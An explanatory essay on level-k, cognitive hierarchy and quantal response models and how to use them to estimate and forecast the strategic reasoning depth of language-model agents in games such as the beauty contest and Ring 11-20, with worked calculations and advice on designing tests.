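# Predicting how AI agents act against opponents with level-k and other models of bounded rationality

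## Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models

Level-k, cognitive hierarchy and quantal response models describe how players with limited reasoning ability choose in a game. A game is any situation in which one party's result depends on what other parties do, such as an auction or a rent negotiation. Economists developed the models in the 1990s and early 2000s because people in laboratory experiments repeatedly played differently from what standard game theory predicts. Researchers now also fit them to AI agents, meaning language models or other learned systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) mentions trading, supply chains and negotiation as areas where such agents have to anticipate what others will do.

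To forecast the behaviour of an AI agent (the target agent), we assign a probability to each action it could take in a given game against a given opponent. An opponent here is any other player, human or AI, whose actions affect the target agent's payoff, including partners as well as rivals. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, similarly define a behavioural model as a rule that takes a description of a game and a few adjustable parameters and returns a probability for every action.

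### The beauty contest and its equilibrium

These ideas are easiest to see in the beauty contest game. Its name comes from John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers try to pick the faces that other readers will pick. In the laboratory version, each player simultaneously chooses a number from 0 to 100, without talking to the others. The player whose number is closest to p times the average, where p is usually two thirds, wins a fixed prize. Tied winners split the prize, and everyone else gets nothing.

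A player's payoff is what they receive at the end of the game. A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what they believe the others will do. A player who expects an average of 60 should name a number near 40. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player would gain by changing only their own.

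For any p below 1, the beauty contest has exactly one equilibrium, in which everybody names 0. *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995) gives a short proof. If p is 2/3 and the highest number anyone names is 40, two thirds of the average is at most 26.7. The player who named 40 would have a better chance of winning with a lower number, so this cannot be an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every other positive number as the highest.

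Naming 0 is nevertheless a poor choice in most groups, because it wins only if nearly everyone else has followed the argument to the end and trusts the rest to have done so too. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) points out that equilibrium assumes both that players respond rationally to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models keep the first assumption and drop the second, while quantal response equilibrium keeps correct beliefs but drops the fully rational response.

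### Level-k

The level-k model starts from a player who does not reason about others at all. In the beauty contest the usual assumption is that this level-0 player picks at random, which gives an average of 50, or picks 50 because it is the obvious middle. That assumed action is the level-0 anchor. A level-1 player believes everyone else is at level 0 and best-responds to that belief, a level-2 player believes everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Each step multiplies the previous guess by p, so the level-k guess is

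guess(k) = 50 × p^k

With p = 2/3, the guesses are 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8, 9.9 and so on, approaching 0. A player's level is the number of best-response steps taken from the anchor of 50, and no finite level reaches the equilibrium of 0.

The formula is slightly simplified because it ignores the effect of a player's own number on the average. In a group of 15, a level-1 player who allowed for this would choose 32.6 instead of 33.3. Nagel saw no sign that her subjects tried to make this correction. The best response also need not be unique, since any number closer to the target than everyone else's wins the same prize. Kader and Lee therefore call 50p^k a "best guess". With only two players, the formula fails. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so 0 can never lose, and every player from level 1 upward should choose it.

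The same recursion works in games where players don't choose numbers. An online textbook chapter, *Level-k thinking*, applies it to two colleagues, A and B, who each decide whether to work or shirk. Each pair of payoffs below lists A's first.

| | B works | B shirks |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 7, 4 | 1, 9 |
| A shirks | 9, −1 | 0, 0 |

B does better by shirking whatever A does, so B shirks at every level from 1 up. Against a B who tosses a coin, A gets an average of 4 from working and 4.5 from shirking, so a level-1 A shirks. A level-2 A expects B to shirk and therefore works, because working then brings 1 and shirking brings 0. Players at higher levels make the same choices, because A working and B shirking is the game's only equilibrium. A forecaster who mistakes a level-1 A for a level-2 A, or the reverse, will therefore predict the wrong action.

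Usually the forecaster does not know a player's level, and players make mistakes. The version of level-k that Wright and Leyton-Brown test accounts for both by assigning a weight to each of levels 0, 1 and 2 and an error rate to levels 1 and 2, then adding up the weighted predictions. Suppose the weights for A are 20%, 50% and 30%, and the error rate is 10%. Level 0 shirks half the time, so it contributes 10 percentage points to the probability of shirking. Level 1 shirks unless it makes a mistake and contributes 45 points, while level 2 shirks only by mistake and contributes 3. The forecast probability that A shirks is therefore 58%. The weights are shares of people when the model describes a population, but they can also represent the forecaster's uncertainty about a single agent's level.

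### Cognitive hierarchy

In a level-k model, a level-3 player works out what levels 0, 1 and 2 would do but then believes that everyone else is at level 2, which is a little odd. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer and colleagues, a player who takes k steps instead believes that the others are spread over all the lower steps, from 0 to k − 1, in their true relative proportions. The player still wrongly assumes that nobody else takes k or more steps.

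To fill in the proportions the model uses a Poisson distribution, a standard one-parameter formula for counts:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who take k steps and τ (tau) is the average number of steps. The share that a k-step player attributes to some lower step h is that step's true share, rescaled so that the lower steps add up to one:

belief of a k-step player about step h = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)]

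When τ = 1.5, about 22.3% of players are at step 0 and 33.5% are at step 1. A step-2 player considers only these two groups, and so believes that 40% of the others are at step 0, guessing 50 on average, and 60% are at step 1, guessing 33.3. The player expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses two thirds of that, 26.7. Level-k predicts a guess of 22.2 for the same player.

The gap widens higher up, as the same calculation shows when carried on:

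| Steps | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess (τ = 1.5) | Share of players (τ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33% |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 13% |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 5% |
| No limit | 0 | 22.3 | – |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player's beliefs approach the true mix of the population as k grows. The population's average guess at this τ is about 33.5, so a player with unlimited steps guesses 22.3, the best reply to that average, rather than 0. In level-k, the player's beliefs move further from the truth as k grows. The difference matters most to a forecaster when agents are highly capable, because that is where the two models' predictions are furthest apart. A very strong reasoner should guess in the low twenties if it expects typical opponents, and near 0 if it expects opponents just below its own level.

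Level-k can also produce strange patterns in market-entry games, where players decide independently whether to enter a market with room for only some of them. A level-1 player expects half the others to enter, so it enters whenever there is room for more than half. A level-2 player expects everyone else to reason that way and does the opposite, and the choice flips again at each further level. Real entry rates rise fairly smoothly with market size. Camerer and colleagues get approximately that pattern from the cognitive hierarchy model, because higher-step players take the places they expect lower-step players to leave open.

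### What people did in the laboratory

Nagel ran the beauty contest with groups of 15 to 18 people, seated far apart, for a prize of 20 marks (about $13) a round. In the four sessions with p = 2/3, the average first-round guess was 36.73, and nobody chose 0. One guess in ten was above 67, although 66.7 does at least as well as any higher guess whatever the others choose.

She checked whether guesses clustered around 50p^k. For p = 2/3, she drew a band from 30 to 37 around level 1 and another from 20 to 25 around level 2. Almost half of all guesses fell into these two bands, with few in the gap between them, and only 6–10% lay at level 3 or beyond. The clustering was statistically significant for each value of p she tried. The pattern across those values could not be explained by an anchor of 100, the natural starting point for someone who eliminates impossible numbers one step at a time.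 The winning number over the p = 2/3 sessions would have been about 25, so people near level 2 played close to optimally against those opponents.

These results explain why level-k became popular, but half the guesses did not fall at level 1 or 2. A guess of 33 also doesn't prove that the player reasoned through the steps. *Level-k thinking* points out that data can match the theory without showing how the subjects were thinking. Not knowing how they were thinking may not matter much for forecasting, provided the theory also matches behavior in the next game.

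Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 beauty contests, including Nagel's. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. (1.61 is mistakenly called the median in the article's introduction.) The estimate is 1.1 for both Nagel's students and a group of 80-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3.7 for game theorists, and close to 0 for some groups of community-college students. In one comparison, it roughly doubled when the stake rose from $1 to $4 per person. Across 60 other games, including matrix games and market entry, the median was 1.55 and the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Camerer and colleagues concluded from these results that τ = 1.5 would give reliable predictions in new games.

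Wright and Leyton-Brown estimate a much lower τ than the recommended 1.5. They pooled ten datasets on two-player games and found a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59. At τ = 0.55, about 58% of players would be at step 0, choosing at random, compared with 22% at τ = 1.5. The estimate is probably low partly because the model assumes that players above step 0 never make mistakes, so any action they would not choose must be attributed to a step-0 player. When the data are noisy, τ therefore reflects carelessness as well as depth of reasoning. I would not assume that τ is 1.5 in a new population, especially one made up of a new kind of player, such as AI agents.

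### Quantal response

Treating mistakes explicitly is the purpose of quantal response. The idea is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones but not always, and that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual form, called logit, the probability of an action depends on its expected payoff and on a precision parameter λ (lambda):

P(action) = e^(λ × its expected payoff) / sum of e^(λ × expected payoff) over all actions

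At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and chooses at random. As λ grows the choice approaches an exact best response. Three actions with expected payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 show how quickly this happens:

| λ | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 | Payoff 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 26.9% | 32.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 9.0% | 24.5% | 66.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.3% |

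Only differences between payoffs matter, so adding 100 to all three would not change the table. But if the payoffs were multiplied by 10, to 10, 20 and 30, a λ of 0.2 would produce the row now listed for a λ of 2. The value of λ therefore depends on the units of the payoffs, and an estimate from a game played for dollars can't be applied to a game played for points without an exchange rate between the two.

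In the work-or-shirk game, the rule predicts different error rates for the two players. At λ = 1, a level-1 A, who would lose half a point by working, shirks with probability 62%, while a level-1 B, who would lose three points, shirks with probability 95%. The level-k model with a flat error rate gives both players the same chance of error.

*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) builds an equilibrium on this rule. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds noisily and has accurate beliefs about the others' noisy choices. The equilibrium probabilities are those that the formula returns unchanged when they are used as beliefs. In the work-or-shirk game at λ = 1, A works 72% of the time and B shirks 98% of the time in equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks to zero.

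How much quantal response equilibrium rules out depends on what it assumes about players' errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without tighter restrictions on the errors, it can fit any behaviour in any game of this type. For example, suppose one action is worth 1 and another 2, and a player misjudges only the poorer one, overrating it by 2 nine times in ten and underrating it by 18 the tenth time. The errors average to zero, yet the player picks the worse action 90% of the time. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that applied work nearly always assumes errors that are independent and follow the same distribution for every action. Under that assumption, the theory predicts that a player will choose the poorer of two actions at most half the time, so data can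 contradict it. A forecaster should therefore fix the error rule before looking at the data.

Quantal response doesn't require accurate beliefs. Quantal level-k, which Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed in 1994, combines it with a limited number of steps of reasoning. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared five established models and found that quantal level-k best predicted unseen human choices. A level-1 player responds noisily to random play. A level-2 player responds noisily to what it believes level 1 does, and may be wrong about how noisy level 1 is. With λ = 1 throughout, a level-2 A in the work-or-shirk game believes that B shirks 95% of the time. Working is then worth about 1.28 to A and shirking about 0.43, so the formula gives a 70% chance that A works, whereas plain level-k predicts that A is certain to work.

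### From people to language-model agents

A language model is trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It becomes an agent when developers add scaffolding, the prompts, control logic and fallback rules that turn its text into actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and reasoning systems as models that use extra computing power on intermediate steps before they give a final answer. Most recent work on strategic play separates reasoning models from standard ones, and Kader and Lee found that the reasoning models they tested were more strategically sophisticated.

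Language models are convenient subjects because researchers can repeat an experiment on the same model many times. Kader and Lee had each model play the same beauty contest 100 times, each time from a fresh prompt, and treated the answers much as they would treat those of 100 people in a laboratory. The answers can differ because the model scores every possible next token and the software then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens.

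That draw uses the same logit formula as above, with 1/temperature in place of λ. Statisticians call the formula softmax, and *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* also uses that name for the quantal response rule. But temperature does not set an agent's λ, because the scores measure how well a token continues the text, which may not match the action's payoff in the game. A model could put nearly all its probability on an action with a low payoff, and lowering the temperature would only make it choose that action more reliably. In Kader and Lee's tests, moving the temperature between 0.25 and 0.75 had little effect on the measured depth of reasoning. Some systems don't let users change the temperature. According to a developer-forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, OpenAI's interface rejects any value but the default of 1. A forecaster has to estimate λ from the agent's choices,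 as with people.

Forecasting an AI agent's actions with any of these models requires several assumptions, each of which can be false independently of the others. One is that the forecaster knows the game, meaning the available actions and the payoffs the agent pursues, which may differ from the payoffs in its instructions. For example, an agent that prefers a fair split to a large win will look irrational when judged by the stated payoffs.

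Level-k forecasts also need an anchor, or starting point for the reasoning, because the measured level depends on it. In the beauty contest, a guess of 30 is near level 1 if reasoning starts from 50, but is level 3 if it starts from 100.

An agent's choice also depends on what it believes about its opponents. Against Nagel's students, a guess of 25 would have won and a guess of 0 would have lost, so an agent that could easily compute the equilibrium might still guess 25 if it expected to play them. The formula would classify that agent as level 2. An observed level therefore reflects both what the agent can work out and what it thinks its opponents will work out, and we can't separate the two from a single choice.

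Last, the agent must act on its belief by choosing the best response to it, or at least by choosing actions with higher payoffs more often. This is a reasonable approximation for people. A language-model agent, however, may state its belief in one part of its output and choose its action in another, so whether the action follows from the belief needs to be tested.

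## Choosing a game and a level-0 starting point

A forecaster can estimate an agent's level by having it play a test game and working out how many steps of reasoning would produce its action. This works only if different levels lead to different actions. In the work-or-shirk game, a player B who shirks could have reasoned one step or fifty, and so could a player who chooses 0 in the two-player beauty contest.

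### When an action identifies a level

Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, state the requirement formally. Let a(0) be the anchor and a(k) the best response to a(k − 1). A game is distinguishable up to level K if no two levels in that range share an action:

a(j) ≠ a(k) whenever 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

They show that a bargaining game that other researchers had used on language models fails this test. Two agents claim items from a shared pool, and each gets what it claimed only if the pool can cover both claims. As long as every item is worth something to an agent, its best response is to claim everything the other agent leaves. Suppose the pool holds 5 apples and 3 pears, and a level-0 agent claims 4 apples and 1 pear. A level-1 agent claims the remaining 1 apple and 2 pears. A level-2 agent claims what that leaves, which is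 4 apples and 1 pear again. For any pool q and any level-0 claim s:

a(1) = q − s

a(2) = q − (q − s) = s = a(0)

Level 3 then repeats level 1, and so on, so a claim can show at most whether the agent's level is odd or even. The proof covers a single round of simultaneous claims, but the original game has alternating offers, and a series of offers might reveal more than a single claim does.

Any game with a finite number of actions stops separating levels at some point, because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat an action. The game separates as many levels as there are different actions in that sequence. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, two players each name a whole number from 50 to 70 and receive that amount. A player who names exactly 2 less than the opponent gets 24 extra, and one who names exactly 1 less gets 8 extra. The sequence runs 70, 68, 66 and so on down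 to 50, which uses only 11 of the 21 possible actions, so the game separates levels 0 to 10. In a beauty contest restricted to whole numbers, levels 9 and 10 coincide, since their guesses of 1.3 and 0.87 both round to 1.

### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar also built a new game, Ring 11–20, for five players arranged in a circle. Each player names a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. There are two bonuses:

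- 10 points for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour
- 3 points for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour

A level-0 player ignores the neighbours and names 20, the number that pays most without a bonus. A level-k player expects both neighbours to play at level k − 1. If the player expects them to name 14 or more, the best response is to go 3 lower, which pays at least 21. If the player expects 11, 12 or 13, going 3 lower pays at most 20, and the best response is to go 7 higher. The payoffs work out as follows:

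| Level | Expected from both neighbours | Best response | Payoff | Lead over next-best number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 | – | – |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 27 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 21 | 1 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 1 |
| 5 | 18 | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 2 |
| 8 | 19 | 16 | 26 | 6 |
| 9 | 16 | 13 | 23 | 3 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 3 |

Placing the ten numbers from 11 to 20 on a clock face shows why level 10 returns to 20. Moving forward 7 places leads to the same number as moving back 3, so every level moves 3 places back. Since 3 and 10 have no common factor greater than 1, the sequence visits all ten numbers before repeating any. Ten moves cover 30 places, exactly three times round, and end at 20.

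The game therefore distinguishes levels 0 to 9 from one another, but a player who names 20 may be at level 0 or level 10. When Zhang and Sarkar gave the game to four language models, the models named 20 in 230 of the 320 trials where level 10 was correct. The researchers excluded these 320 trials from their accuracy figures.

The rises in the sequence guard against a shortcut. In the 50-to-70 game, a model that works out the first step, from 70 to 68, can get the level-8 answer by subtracting 2 eight times, without thinking about any opponent. In Ring 11–20, repeating the first step gives 20, 17, 14, 11, 8, 5, 2. This goes wrong at level 4, where the correct answer is 18, and the error is visible because 8, 5 and 2 belong to no level. This matters to forecasters because an agent that only continues a pattern will probably fail in games that have no such pattern. But a model that noticed the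 clock-face rule could still skip the reasoning.

### Measuring depth without an anchor

The ring layout comes from an earlier experiment on people, reported in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015). Each player's payoff depends on their own action and that of one neighbour, whose payoff depends on the next neighbour, and so on. The last player has an action that is best whatever anyone else does. Kneeland compared choices in two rings that differed only in the last player's payoffs. A player several places away has a reason to react to the change only after reasoning through everyone in between, so the distance at which a player still reacts shows how many steps of reasoning they take.

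Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational, meaning they best-responded to some belief, and 71% also believed that others were rational. The share fell to 44% for subjects who also believed that others believed others were rational, and to 22% with one more level of belief.

This method needs no anchor because it doesn't depend on what players believe about somebody who doesn't reason. *Two Approaches to Iterated Reasoning in Games* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Kneeland, 2020) describes this as an important difference between level-k analysis, which fixes players' beliefs from outside, and the analysis of reasoning about rationality, which allows any starting beliefs. The drawback for forecasting is that we can't predict an agent's action from its number of steps of reasoning in a game where no player has an obviously best action. Zhang and Sarkar also point out that Kneeland's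 design stops at about four steps because it was meant for people.

Dropping the anchor doesn't remove the influence of the game either. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can change the measured depth enough to invalidate it, and propose a special class of ring games as a remedy. I would use a ring game to check an agent's depth, and level-k with an explicit anchor to forecast its actions.

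### Three candidate anchors

The usual starting point is uniform random play, in which a level-0 player chooses every action with equal probability. Wright and Leyton-Brown note in *Level-0 Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* that almost all existing work assumes this. Uniform random play requires no knowledge of the players and works in any game with a finite list of actions.

A second option is the action that looks best when the player ignores what the opponent will do. Zhang and Sarkar find it by treating every bonus as already won and maximising what remains, which gives 20 in Ring 11–20. *A Formal Separation Between* (2018) mentions two other methods, picking the action with the best possible outcome (maxmax) or the one with the best worst-case outcome (maxmin). They give different actions in the work-or-shirk game, where A shirks under maxmax because shirking could yield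 9, but works under maxmin because the worst outcome is 1 for working and 0 for shirking.

Choosing random play instead of one of these anchors can change an agent's measured level. In Ring 11–20, a random neighbour has a 1 in 20 chance of naming the number that triggers a bonus. The larger bonus is then worth only half a point on average, so a level-1 player names 20 and a level-2 player names 17. An agent that names 17 is therefore at level 1 under Zhang and Sarkar's anchor, but at level 2 if level 0 plays randomly.

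The gap is much wider in their all-pay auction, where two players each bid from 0 to 10 and both pay their own bid. The higher bidder wins 12, and each gets 6 in a tie. Zhang and Sarkar's level-0 player is cautious and bids 0. Each further level bids one more than the last, so a bid of 10 indicates level 10. Against a random opponent, though, a bid of b wins outright with probability b/11 and ties with probability 1/11, so

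expected profit = (12b + 6)/11 − b = (b + 6)/11

This rises with b, and the best bid is 10. The same observed bid now indicates level 1.

| Observed action | Level if level 0 ignores the opponent | Level if level 0 is random |
|---|---|---|
| 17 in Ring 11–20 | 1 | 2 |
| Bid of 1 in the auction | 1 | 3 |
| Bid of 10 in the auction | 10 | 1 |

Zhang and Sarkar avoided the ambiguity in part of their experiment by describing the level-0 player in the prompt. Those trials measure how well a model works up through the levels from a given starting point, but a forecaster usually also needs to know which starting point the model would use on its own.

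Predictions of human play are more accurate when level-0 players are assumed to respond to payoffs rather than choose at random. *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games* (2016) models level-0 play with a weighted sum of four features of an action: whether it is the maxmax choice, whether it is the maxmin choice, whether it could lead to the fairest outcome, and whether it gives the highest payoff if both players choose the same action. This improved the predictions of level-k, cognitive hierarchy and the noisy version of cognitive hierarchy, with the largest gains for the two weaker models. The best model put more than a third of the players at level 0, so the level-0 assumption directly predicts how many players will act, as well as being the starting point for predicting the rest.

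A neural network can also learn the level-0 rule from data, but a complex enough rule may itself include reasoning about the opponent, and then the number of steps above it means little. *ElementaryNet* (2025) points out this problem and avoids it by restricting the network to a class of rules that provably can't do such reasoning.

The third candidate is the most salient action, the one that stands out. Salience matters most when the payoffs don't favour any action, as in hide-and-seek, where one player hides in one of several boxes and the other opens one. Every box is equally good against an opponent who picks at random, so with a uniform anchor, all levels play at random. *Fatal attraction* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) instead assumes that level-0 players favour salient boxes.

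Li and Camerer (2021), in *Predictable Effects of Visual Salience in Experimental Decisions and Games*, estimated salience with an algorithm trained on records of where people look in pictures, rather than judging it by intuition. They fitted a model to people's choices in a hide-and-seek game played on images, then used it to predict choices in a matching game, where two players win by choosing the same spot. The model fit only about 10% worse than one trained on the matching game itself. This is a fairly weak test of the levels, though, because players at every level choose salient spots in a matching game.

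Players' levels were also hard to identify in hide-and-seek. Using a cognitive hierarchy model, Li and Camerer estimated τ at 0.1 for seekers, which implies that about 90% of them did not reason about the hider at all. Using a level-k model, they estimated that 66% of seekers were at level 3. The two models fitted the data about equally well.

Salience also depends on how the options appear. Li and Camerer asked 61 students to coordinate on a meeting place on a map, and 59% chose the bridge. When other people chose from a written list of ten places on the same map, 5% chose the bridge and 49% chose "x on the map". A language-model agent that reads its options as text may respond to different features than either group did, so I would not use human eye movements to set its level-0 starting point.

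### Whether one anchor works across games

An anchor is much more useful if it carries over from a test game to a new one. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested this by having 280 students choose from rows of four or eight boxes. One box in each row was meant to be the odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some students played hide-and-seek. Others played a coordination game, in which both players won by choosing the same box, and a discoordination game, in which both won by choosing different boxes.

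The boxes differed only in their labels. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reasoned that a player who doesn't think about the opponent can respond only to the labels, and should therefore behave the same way in all the games. In the coordination game, every level from 1 up copies the most common level-0 choice, so the researchers could infer that choice from the coordinators' behavior instead of assuming it. The coordinators chose the odd box 79% of the time with four boxes and 76% with eight.

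If level 0 favours the odd box, level-k theory predicts the following for the other roles:

| Level | Discoordinator | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | avoids it | avoids it | chooses it |
| 2 | chooses it | avoids it | avoids it |
| 3 | avoids it | chooses it | avoids it |
| 4 | chooses it | chooses it | chooses it |

Levels 1, 2 and 3 each choose the odd box in one role out of three, and level 4 chooses it in all three. If the mix of levels is the same in each role, the odd box must be chosen at least 33.3% of the time, averaged across roles. The students' averages were 21.8% with four boxes and 16.4% with eight. Allowing for mistakes at the rate seen in the coordination game lowers the minimum to 31.0% and 27.6% respectively, still well above the students' averages.

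Hargreaves Heap and colleagues concluded that level-0 behaviour would have to differ between hiders, seekers and coordinators. But those roles differ only in their strategic situation, so level-0 behaviour that varies with them is hard to call non-strategic.

Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that the test was unfair. He argued that even a naive player can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding, and that calling level 0 naive was never meant to deny this. He also cited evidence that people in coordination games often use team reasoning, in which each player looks for the rule that would work best if everybody followed it. Team reasoning is not level-k reasoning, so the coordinators' choices may not reveal a level-0 anchor.

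The two sides also disagree about what a good fit proves. In the earlier hide-and-seek experiments that *Fatal attraction* analyses, both hiders and seekers favoured the least conspicuous box, seekers more than hiders. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues counted 18 possible patterns of this general kind and found that plausible level-k models could reproduce seven of them, so reproducing the observed one is weak evidence for level-k. Crawford answered that the patterns should not count equally, because rival theories based on equilibrium have no good explanation for the one that occurred.

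Measurements of salience weaken the case for the model in *Fatal attraction*. For boxes labelled A, B, A, A, the model depends on the two end boxes being the most salient and the third box the least. Wolff (2016) measured salience in nine ways in *Elicited salience and salience-based level-k*, for instance by asking people to click on any box, guess what others had clicked, or rate how conspicuous each box was. B was the most salient on every measure, and the last box was never more salient than the third. When level-0 behavior was based on these measurements, the model fitted the hide-and-seek data little better than equilibrium did.

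Whichever side is right, forecasters should retest an anchor estimated in a coordination game before using it in hide-and-seek, and vice versa, because Crawford himself does not expect one level-k model to cover both. These experiments were on people, and an AI agent's anchor could be more stable or less stable than people's.

### Checks before collecting data

The first check is to compute the best response to each level by trying every action, instead of extending a pattern by hand. In one of Zhang and Sarkar's games, two players demand shares of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the lower demand still earns 80% of its value and the higher one earns nothing. The best responses at successive levels fall by one from 20 to 11 and then skip to 9, because demanding 10 against 11 earns only 8, while demanding 9 earns 9. The same calculation reveals ties, where two actions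 are equally good and the level doesn't predict a single action.

The forecaster should then check how many more points each best response earns than the next-best action. In Ring 11–20, the difference is 7 points at level 1 but only 1 point at levels 3 and 4. An agent that follows the quantal response rule with λ = 1 would play the level-1 action over 99% of the time, but the level-3 action only about 63% of the time. Its most likely mistake at level 3 is to name 20, with a probability of about 23%, which the forecaster would record as level 0. Changing the bonuses to widen the smallest differences would make the game more reliable.

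It also helps to work out how often an agent with no strategy would appear to have a level. Half the numbers in Ring 11–20 correspond to a level, so an agent that picks from 1 to 20 at random will appear to have one 50% of the time. A small slip can also change the inferred level a lot, because 16, 17 and 18 correspond to levels 8, 1 and 4. A single choice in this game is therefore poor evidence of an agent's level, and the forecaster should plan for repeated trials and at least one other game.

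Prompts should be worded the same way at every level. Zhang and Sarkar described opponents in ordinary language up to level 3 and named the level directly from level 4 up, so their results mix the effect of greater depth with the effect of the new wording.

The forecaster should test the anchor separately, for example by adapting Wolff's clicking task and asking the agent to pick from the same options, in the same format, with no payoffs attached. The forecaster can then list the level that each action would indicate under every anchor that remains plausible, and choose a game in which those lists agree as much as possible. Where they still disagree, the forecaster should choose one anchor and record it before the agent plays, because an anchor chosen afterwards can make many different results look like level-k reasoning.

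## Estimating an AI agent's level and testing it in other games

After choosing a game and an anchor, the forecaster has the agent play many times and looks for the mix of levels that best fits its choices. That mix can be used to predict the agent's play in the same game, but it is much less reliable for predicting play in a different one.

### Collecting the choices

Each trial should start from a fresh prompt, so that the agent can't see its earlier answers. The forecaster should also check beforehand that the agent understands the rules. Kader and Lee asked each of their six models a set of questions 25 times. Some of the questions listed the opponents' choices and asked for the best reply. All six answered these well for the beauty contest. In a less familiar two-player guessing game, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got them wrong almost every time, so Kader and Lee left both out of that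 game. Without such a check, the forecaster can't tell whether an agent with a low estimate reasons only a step or two or has misread the payoffs.

The tested agent should match the deployed one exactly, including the numerical precision at which the model runs. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of one model family, Qwen 2.5, on the beauty contest. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9 on average when compressed to four bits per parameter, but 44.5 at eight bits and 39.2 at sixteen. A forecaster who tested only the four-bit version would have concluded that the model was an equilibrium player.

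The layout of a prompt occasionally affects behaviour too. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models in five games and varied the prompts. Changes that only rearranged the same information shifted behaviour in 8 of 71 comparisons, but one such change, reversing the order of the two available actions, lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. If the deployed agent will see its options in varying orders, the test should vary them as well.

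### From choices to level shares

An agent rarely names the exact number that its level predicts, so the estimate needs a noise model, which is a rule for how far choices stray. Let f(k) be the share of level k, and let h(k, y) be the probability that a level-k player names the number y. The probability of seeing y is then

P(y) = f(0) × h(0, y) + f(1) × h(1, y) + f(2) × h(2, y) + …

Maximum likelihood estimation picks the shares that make the observed choices as probable as possible. Products of many small probabilities are awkward to handle, so in practice the software maximises the sum of their logarithms:

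log-likelihood = ln P(first choice) + ln P(second choice) + …

Suppose an agent plays the two-thirds beauty contest ten times and names 21, 22, 22, 22, 23, 28, 33, 33, 34 and 50. Players at levels 1, 2 and 3 should name 33, 22 and 15, rounded to whole numbers. Assume a player at one of these levels names that level's number 40% of the time, each number one away from it 20%, and each number two away 10%. A level-0 player names each whole number from 0 to 100 with probability 1/101.

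A guess of 22 then has probability f(0)/101 + 0.4 × f(2), and a guess of 34 has probability f(0)/101 + 0.2 × f(1). The guesses of 28 and 50 are out of reach for every level except 0, so each has probability f(0)/101. Three candidate sets of shares compare as follows:

| Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 60% | 0% | minus infinity |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −32.2 |
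| 21.4% | 29.3% | 49.3% | 0% | −28.8 |

The last row is the maximum, and its shares make the ten guesses about 31 times as probable as equal shares do. The top row fails because it gives the guesses of 28 and 50 no chance. To avoid this, Kader and Lee include a player who chooses at random. The level-0 share therefore includes every choice the other levels can't explain, even those made by a sensible rule that the model leaves out.

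The estimated shares also depend heavily on the noise model. The guess of 28 lies about halfway between 33 and 22, so if the model allowed choices to differ from a level's prediction by six instead of two, it would assign the guess to level 1 or 2, and the level-0 share would fall by roughly half. Kader and Lee estimate the spread along with the shares instead of fixing it in advance.

Ten guesses are far too few to estimate the level-2 share precisely. In the example, a rough 95% interval for that share runs from 18% to 80%. With 100 guesses in the same proportions, it would still run from about 40% to 59%. Kader and Lee obtain their intervals by bootstrap, refitting the model to many samples drawn at random from the original answers.

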